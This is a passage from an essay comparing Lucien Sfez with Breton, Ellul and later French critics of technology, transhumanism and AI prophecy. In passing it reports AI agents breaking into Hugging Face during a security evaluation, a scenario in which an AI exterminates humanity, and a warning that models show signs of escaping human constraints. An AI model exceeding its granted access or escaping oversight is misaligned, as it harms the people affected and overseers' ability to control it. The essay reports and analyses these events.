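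Sfez borrowed the explanation from the philosopher Jean-Marie Schaeffer, who found four causes: the author's reputation as a biographer, the book's presentation, its faithful imitation of a scholar's style, and its mixing of an invented man with real ones. Sfez himself concluded that *Marbot* had closed the gap that a fiction must leave for the reader's imagination, and wrote that the opposite of the plausible here is the too similar.

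*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In one ending its AI exterminates humanity, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control. Three of Schaeffer's four causes are present here. Kokotajlo already had a reputation, because his 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 had held up well. The scenario has the footnotes, charts and technical supplements of a research report, and OpenBrain deals with the real governments of the United States and China.

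The two works differ in presentation. "AI 2027" is presented as a scenario, and its two incompatible endings mean that no one can mistake it for a chronicle. Readers are more likely to mistake it for a firm prediction, especially with a year in the title. A note added later explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, while the dates by which they gave it even odds were somewhat later.

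The detail can also mislead because each added event makes a story more vivid but less likely. Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. A reader who finds *AI 2027* convincing because it is so thorough has made a mistake similar to that of Hildesheimer's critics. But the mistake concerns this particular sequence of events, and the general claim that AI systems could soon speed up their own development and escape control doesn't depend on the story about OpenBrain.

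Sfez thought that histories of technology often close the gap in the same way, by presenting the machines around us as proof of what awaits us. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which nothing returns, so the image presents a forecast as an irreversible fact. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a calmer line from the same essay, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit".

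In his reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when the default is that it won't be. Both men expect superintelligence, but they disagree about what it will do to us. Pointing out that each is telling a story doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### From religious form to doubt

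Many critics go further than Sfez and use the religious form of AI talk as a reason to disbelieve it. Madrid, in *Filosofía de la Inteligencia Artificial*, for example, describes the myth of AI as an eschatology (a doctrine of the last things) with apocalyptic overtones, spread by science fiction, transhumanists and futurologists. Written out, the usual argument runs like this:

1. Predictions about superintelligence have a religious form, with an end of history and a salvation or a doom.
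2. Stories of that form spread because they answer wishes and fears.
3. So the predictions are probably false, or at least doubtful.

The first premise is true of some texts but only partly true of others, as Yudkowsky and Soares show. The second is reasonable. But the conclusion doesn't follow. People longed to fly for thousands of years before anyone did, for example, so a story can answer a wish and also be true.

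A more careful version would treat the form as evidence. How much it should then move us depends on a ratio:

odds after noticing the form = odds before × (chance of this form if the prediction is true ÷ chance of this form if it is false)

The form of a prediction counts against it only if false predictions take that form more often than true ones. In general they may well do so, since people have announced many ends of the world. But if machines really were about to surpass us in everything, sober people would also talk about the end of an era, and some would talk about salvation. On this subject, true predictions would probably take this form almost as often as false ones, and arguments about how AI systems actually behave can easily outweigh the small difference.

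Sfez couldn't have used the argument without giving up his own theory that fictions drive technique and that some of them get built. Gabriel Azaïs, writing in the magazine Ill Will, instead rejects the millenarian reading of the singularity and proposes to read it as an allegory of the present. That reading may be fruitful, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is true.

People who work on AI risk have answered a similar argument, which points to past alarms that came to nothing. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed a version which holds that we should not fear AI because authorities once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless. Alexander replied that such a case proves only that alarms can be false, which nobody had denied. One could add that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction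 of human extinction, so any such prediction whose outcome people can examine will have failed.

I do think the argument from form keeps some force where a reader has nothing to go on except the speaker's word.

Altman assures his readers that the least likely part of the work is already done. Few of them can check this, and the company he runs gains if they believe it. Sfez's concept of the all-powerful narrator is a useful warning here, though it applies to any interested party, religious or not.

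### What happened to some of the stories

The year-2000 bug was a real fault. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and very little failed when the date changed. Sfez called the breakdown fictitious, but the repairs may have prevented it. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that the alarm was exaggerated, although they benefited from software that others had corrected. Sfez called a utopia that people build a "realised utopia", but he had no term for a catastrophe that people prevent because they believed in it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares hope their own story will become.

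In mathematics, a promise about AI that sounded like science fiction in 2024 has since come true. Amodei wrote that year that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and would be able to prove unsolved theorems. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. It doesn't follow that the promised cures will arrive on time, because medical research, unlike a proof, requires patients and cell cultures, and Amodei himself expects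 experiments to slow biology down.

Madrid also supported his scepticism with a factual claim, now dated, that self-driving cars still needed human intervention. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though remote staff still help them out of difficulties. The claim about cars was worth making because it could be tested against events, unlike the word "eschatology".

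The event most relevant to the warnings happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation that the independent evaluator METR later investigated. This supports one step in the case for catastrophe, that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do, but it is far from showing that they could cause extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that AI leaders turned to talking about the singularity that month, and that Altman was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence. A security failure could therefore be taken as a sign of progress, which is fairly good evidence for Sfez's remark about love of technique, at least among AI leaders.

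A warning from Beijing is a test case for readings that trace fears of AI to Christianity. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The party is officially atheist, and China has never had a Christian majority.

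A defender of the Christian reading could answer partly from Sfez, who describes in *La communication* a myth of final reconciliation that people first called the kingdom of God on earth and later called communism. On that view, a Marxist journal's ideas also descend from Christianity. Chinese writers have probably read the American ones, too. But if they borrowed the warning without the faith that is supposed to explain it, they must have found some other reason to take it seriously.

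## How does Sfez differ from Breton, Ellul and later French critics?

Sfez was one of several French writers who saw a utopia or a religion in modern technology. The most important comparisons are with the sociologist Philippe Breton, who studied the same ideology of communication, and Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), who taught law in Bordeaux and wrote about technique for four decades. All three thought people expect far more from technology than it can give. They disagreed about why people do so, whether technique develops by itself, and what it threatens.

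| | Where the faith in technology comes from | Does technique act by itself? | What the critic defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sfez | Stories with an old utopian form | No, it needs stories to enter social life | Politics, and the difference between a thing and talk about it |
| Breton | The horrors of the Second World War, followed by cybernetics | No | Inner life and direct contact between people |
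| Ellul | A need for the sacred that has lost its other objects | Yes | A freedom that comes from Christian faith |

Sfez rarely said what he was defending, so his last entry is partly an inference. In *La technique comme fiction*, he complained that leading politicians of every party had abandoned the best-tested principles of political organisation for the advertising slogans of Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte. He also thought that the history of technology was replacing political history as national memory, and that governments hoped to unite citizens around it.

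### Breton and the man without an interior

The utopias Sfez criticizes go back to Thomas More, whereas Breton dates the utopia of communication to the 1940s. In *L'Utopie de la communication* (1992), he looked to that decade to explain why communication had become so prominent in modern societies. Badir (1994) sets out Breton's three causes in *Lectures*, a review for the journal *Hermès*. The genocide of the Jews and other crimes of the age seemed possible only because their perpetrators had hidden them, so a society without secrets seemed to offer protection. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener supplied a theory for such a society. New communication machines then spread fast enough to make the idea credible.

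Wiener's theory was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. In this theory, every system drifts towards entropy, a disorder in which information disappears. A system can resist this for a while through feedback, by receiving messages about the effects of its actions and correcting itself, as a thermostat does. If a society works this way, communication keeps it from falling into disorder.

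Breton thought this also changed the idea of a human being. If people consist of the messages they exchange, they need no soul and hardly any body. He called the result a "man without an interior"; he and society are transparent to each other. Breton also thought the utopia had backfired, because when every message counts equally, people lose their bearings, and some turn to movements that offer simple values and somebody to exclude.

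Badir found the book persuasive but complained that it explains both a thing and its opposite. In Breton's account, modern people no longer act on convictions, yet they follow ideologies that appeal to firm convictions. Breton could reply that people without convictions are the most likely to look for them, but he would need to show that the same people go through both stages.

Like Sfez, Breton treated fiction as an influence on technology. Breton (2000), in *À propos du « monde solaire » d'Asimov*, examined Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, set on the planet Solaria. Each Solarian lives alone on a vast estate among robots and meets other people only as three-dimensional images. Physical presence disgusts them, and one character shudders at the thought of breathing air that someone else has exhaled. Foetuses grow outside the womb, and eugenics is the rule. Breton called such fiction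 a guide to action for the people who build networks. He didn't use Sfez's five markers, but Solaria would fit those of isolation, hygiene and technique well.

In the same article, Breton rejected Negroponte's claim that the internet was weaving a new social fabric, because individualism is much older than computers. He traced it to the Stoics and Saint Augustine, for whom a private inner life still came with duties to others, whereas the Solarians have kept the separate individual and given up society.

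In a 2002 footnote, Sfez listed Breton, along with the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein and the anthropologist Jack Goody, among serious authors who never practise simplistic determinism.

### Was Wiener a utopian?

Breton's history depends heavily on Wiener, whose books are gloomier than one would expect from the founder of a utopia. Martin (2014), in *Norbert Wiener*, calls Wiener a pragmatist who wanted people to choose well between possible futures but expected them to choose badly. Wiener feared that armies would automate their weapons, and wanted programs to stop before any step that humans could not reverse. He predicted that computers would devalue the work of the brain as earlier machines had devalued manual labour, and that an economic crisis would follow. He also warned that the future would not be a "comfortable hammock" in which mechanical slaves wait on us.

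This rules out reading Wiener as an optimist, but he could still be a utopian. Martin herself finds in his books a preference for small communities with little hierarchy and plenty of feedback. In 2000, Breton attributed a similar ideal to him, a libertarian society in which communication networks replace the state. A writer can expect the worst and still describe a better society, as Thomas More did in *Utopia*, whose first part attacks the England of his day.

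Martin's point about influence is harder for Breton to answer. Hackers and free-software developers seldom mention Wiener, though some historians treat them as his heirs. Ideas can spread without credit to their author, but then someone has to show how they spread.

The sociologist Céline Lafontaine tried to do this in *L'empire cybernétique* (2004), which extends Breton's argument from public enthusiasm to academic theory. Robillard (2005) summarises her account in *Céline Lafontaine, L'empire cybernétique*. At the Macy conferences, cyberneticians met social scientists such as Gregory Bateson, who brought their concepts into anthropology. Lafontaine also finds these concepts in the structuralism of Claude Lévi-Strauss and Jacques Lacan, and later in Jacques Derrida and Gilles Deleuze. She describes Bateson's human subject as a creature of codes with no interior, much like the one Breton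 describes.

Robillard admires these readings but objects that resemblances between theories can't show how private foundations and military funding spread those theories. He also judged the cybernetic project largely a failure, because researchers had repeatedly failed to reproduce human behaviour as information. That was fair in 2005, but it doesn't hold for machines that now converse, write programs and prove theorems.

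Sfez's account doesn't depend on a founder, so doubts about Wiener hardly affect it. But because the utopian form has existed since Thomas More, it cannot explain why communication became so attractive after 1945 and not in 1880, while Breton at least offers a reason.

### Ellul and the technical system

Ellul used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in everything, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. He explained its prestige in *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), in a passage that Obadia quotes at the start of *La technologie, nouvel horizon du sacré ?* (2024). Ellul argued that people who live among machines know that nothing spiritual remains anywhere. But human beings can't live without the sacred, so they transfer their sense of it to technique, even though technique destroyed what they once held sacred.

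Obadia thinks events have kept confirming this. One of his examples is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who announced a church of artificial intelligence in 2017. But Obadia separates actual religious practice from enthusiasm that only resembles it, and most of the evidence is of the second kind. Ellul's conclusion rests on the premise that nobody can live without the sacred. If some people can, their excitement about a new machine may not be religious. Sfez avoids this difficulty because he examines the content of the stories and makes no claim about what everyone needs.

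Sfez and Ellul are much further apart on whether technique acts by itself. Rognon (2017), in *Le post-humain*, explains Ellul's view that technique now grows without any decisive human intervention. An innovation in one field sets off innovations in others, and people do things because they have become possible. Economics doesn't restrain this growth, since states pour money into space travel, and neither does politics, since the United States and the Soviet Union pursued the same growth under opposite regimes. When France elected François Mitterrand in May 1981, Ellul wrote in *Le Monde* that nothing important had happened.

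Ellul meant that nobody can steer the whole system or keep its benefits without its damage, not that machines have a will of their own. This differs from the fear that an AI agent will pursue its own goals, and either concern could be true without the other.

According to Rognon, one of the two laws of Ellul's technical society is that whatever is technically possible will necessarily be done. His own example, space travel, is evidence against it. Americans last walked on the Moon in 1972 and then stayed away for more than half a century, though they had shown they could get there. Another counterexample comes from Ellul's own life. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau organised resistance to a state plan to develop the Aquitaine coast, and they kept much of it from being built on. An Ellulian can answer that local victories leave the system intact, but then it's hard to say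 what would count as evidence against the system's autonomy.

Sfez made a similar complaint about determinism in general, and in *Technique et idéologie* he added that people's answers to the question of determinism express their desires and their view of the world. He did not direct this at Ellul by name. *La technique comme fiction* doesn't mention Ellul, and it traces a line of determinists from Kropotkin through Patrick Geddes and Lewis Mumford to Marshall McLuhan. The disagreement between Sfez and Ellul is therefore largely inferred from their positions.

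Ellul, like Sfez, kept the word "technology" for discourse about technique. He published a book about that discourse, *Le bluff technologique*, in 1988, the same year as Sfez's *Critique de la communication*. Ellul thought the discourse helps people to accept a system that would continue to grow anyway, but Sfez thought that technique could not spread into social life without the help of fiction.

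The singularity is a useful case for choosing between these critics. In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, the philosopher Vaccari (2020) lists the five features that Ellul attributed to technique: automatism, monism, universalism, autonomy and self-augmentation. He finds self-augmentation in Kurzweil's forecast of endless acceleration. He also accuses Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, of repackaging Ellul's idea without credit in *What Technology Wants*. Ellul's description of technique has thus survived among technology enthusiasts.

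Vaccari argues that describing technology as an unstoppable force hides the few powerful people who direct it and profit from it. This supports Sfez, because if companies gain from the belief that nobody can stop technology, then the autonomy of technique is itself one of the stories that give technique its power. Vaccari's argument doesn't refute Ellul, though, since technique could be autonomous even if companies benefit from people believing that it is.

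Vaccari mistakenly calls Ellul a Catholic. Ellul was a Protestant who sat on the national synod and national council of the Reformed Church of France for more than twenty years. Rognon argues that readers who keep Ellul's sociology and drop his Christian ethics mutilate the work, since Ellul could describe a world without a way out only because his hope lay beyond it. Ellul called devotion to technique idolatry and set against it a freedom found in faith. He declined to say what a Christian way of life should look like because he feared making it into another set of rules.

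### Can technique found institutions?

Sfez differed most clearly from Ellul when he asked, in *Technique et idéologie*, whether the stories told about technique could found institutions, as some fictions have. The social contract never took place, but the story of it helped people justify new kinds of state, and the story of a primitive communism did something similar for revolutionaries.

Sfez looked at three groups of storytellers. Engineers produce images that never form a whole. Industrialists and investors waver between utopia and talk of competition. Advertisers are the most coherent, but they manage this by leaving out the machines and talking about nature, freedom and love. Sfez concluded that such images impress people but have not so far united them in a way that could found a political order.

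Pierre Musso, whose work on cyberspace also builds on Sfez, takes up this conclusion in *Le désir technologique de Dieu* (2020). In the abstract, he credits Sfez with showing that technique isn't "instituting", and adds that the company that uses it can be. On this view, industry gives technique its social place. Musso also describes Silicon Valley's ideology as "technico-mystical", inherited from cybernetics and revived by the New Age movement. He combines Sfez's theory with a genealogy close to Breton's. By including the company, he also partly answers Miège's complaint that Sfez deals only in ideas.

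### Critics of transhumanism and AI

In *Humain, posthumain* (2003), the philosopher Dominique Lecourt argued that "techno-prophets", who promise a world beyond human limits, and "bio-catastrophists", who foresee the end of humanity, are mirror images with the same theological assumptions. This resembles Sfez's suggestion that stories of technological breakdown express a love of technique. But Lecourt didn't always distance himself from the catastrophists. In his foreword to Rey (2019), in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, he asks whether our children will live in a world run by AI systems and a few genetically engineered masters.

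Olivier Rey, a mathematician turned philosopher, calls transhumanism a technological survivalism. He bases this on an article in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers four futures for humanity: extinction, repeated collapse, a stable plateau or a posthuman condition. Bostrom thinks the middle two grow less likely over longer periods, which leaves a choice between becoming posthuman and dying out. In the later *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, Rey (2020) compares transhumanists to the serpent in Genesis, who tells humans they can become like gods by ignoring a limit.

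That text also contains the closest parallel to Sfez's Great Health. Rey describes a plan by Verily, Google's health company, to sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and monitor their bodies for at least four years. He objects that real health means not having to think about health. Sfez's Emily, who had healthy organs removed as a precaution, would have illustrated the point well, but Rey doesn't cite Sfez.

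Jean-Michel Besnier (2023), in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, says that transhumanists call for the singularity as if for salvation (*le Salut*), a word that Sfez avoided. He compares them with the Gnostics, early Christian sects who believed that a clumsy or malicious maker had botched the creation and that knowledge would prepare the way for its repair. He defends human vulnerability against this outlook. He also denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment, because they want a break with humanity rather than its progress.

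The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia also compares believers in the singularity to Gnostics in *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017). But he adds a technical objection, that computing power can't keep growing indefinitely and that speed alone doesn't make machines more intelligent. The second claim has held up badly, since developers have made AI models much more capable partly by training them with more computing power.

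Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-industrial collective from Grenoble, is closer to Ellul than to Sfez. It proudly took the title of its *Manifeste des chimpanzés du futur* (2017) from the prediction that people who refuse enhancement will be the chimpanzees of the future. The collective opposes the technological society as a whole, whereas Sfez did not object to medicines or transplants.

In *Les Prophètes de l'IA* (2024), the journalist Thibault Prévost argues that Silicon Valley's AI companies promote apocalyptic predictions because fear of a future superintelligence increases their power and draws attention away from the harm their products do now. He is mainly concerned with who profits from these predictions, a subject Sfez treated only in passing. Like the argument from religious form, Prévost's argument does not settle whether the danger exists.

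Defilippi (2021), in *Transhumanisme et effondrement entre utopie et idéologie*, compares transhumanists with French writers who expect industrial civilisation to collapse. He uses the philosopher Paul Ricœur's distinction between ideology, which holds a society together, and utopia, which questions it. By these definitions, transhumanism looks mostly ideological, since it promises new bodies but leaves the economic order alone. The writers on collapse are more utopian because they try to imagine another way of living.

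Sfez had called the Great Health more utopia than ideology, so Defilippi seems to contradict him. Much of the disagreement is about words, because Sfez recognised a utopia mainly by its narrative form, while Defilippi asks whether it breaks with the existing order. Defilippi also unintentionally helps Sfez by observing that both movements have replaced the island of the old utopias with the whole planet, the only island left. Sfez's first marker could then apply to global utopias, but only in name, because nobody is left outside, as with Kurzweil's threshold.

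### Likeness without proven influence

Musso is the only one of these later critics who clearly builds on Sfez. Defilippi's bibliography doesn't include Sfez. Lecourt, Besnier, Ganascia, Pièces et main d'œuvre and Prévost resemble him in places, but that doesn't show that he influenced them.

Rey, Besnier and Ganascia all compare transhumanists to Gnostics, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks because they may not have reached the comparison independently. Rey takes the idea partly from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who described modernity as a growth of Gnosticism in 1952. Lecourt directed the Institut Diderot when it published Rey's lecture, and the institute later published Besnier's. Ideas can pass between people in such circles through conversation, without being cited. The comparison may also be obvious enough from transhumanist books that several readers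 made it on their own.

These critics were also often writing about different things. Ellul published his main thesis in 1954, less than two years after the discovery of DNA's structure and long before the personal computer. Rognon says that Ellul never really knew transhumanism, though he sensed it coming. Breton was thinking of the media and Sfez of the genome. Any answer to what Ellul would have made of language models applies his principles to something he never studied.

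A deeper difference is that Ellul and Rey draw on religious belief in their critiques, while Sfez does not. When Ellul calls devotion to technique idolatry, he means that people are giving a false god what they owe to the true one. Rey's use of Genesis also assumes that the biblical limit is a gift. Sfez called the Great Health a true religion because of its themes, without comparing it to a truer one. A secular reader can accept Ellul's observations about efficiency, but not his charge of idolatry, which makes no sense without a God whom technique has displaced.
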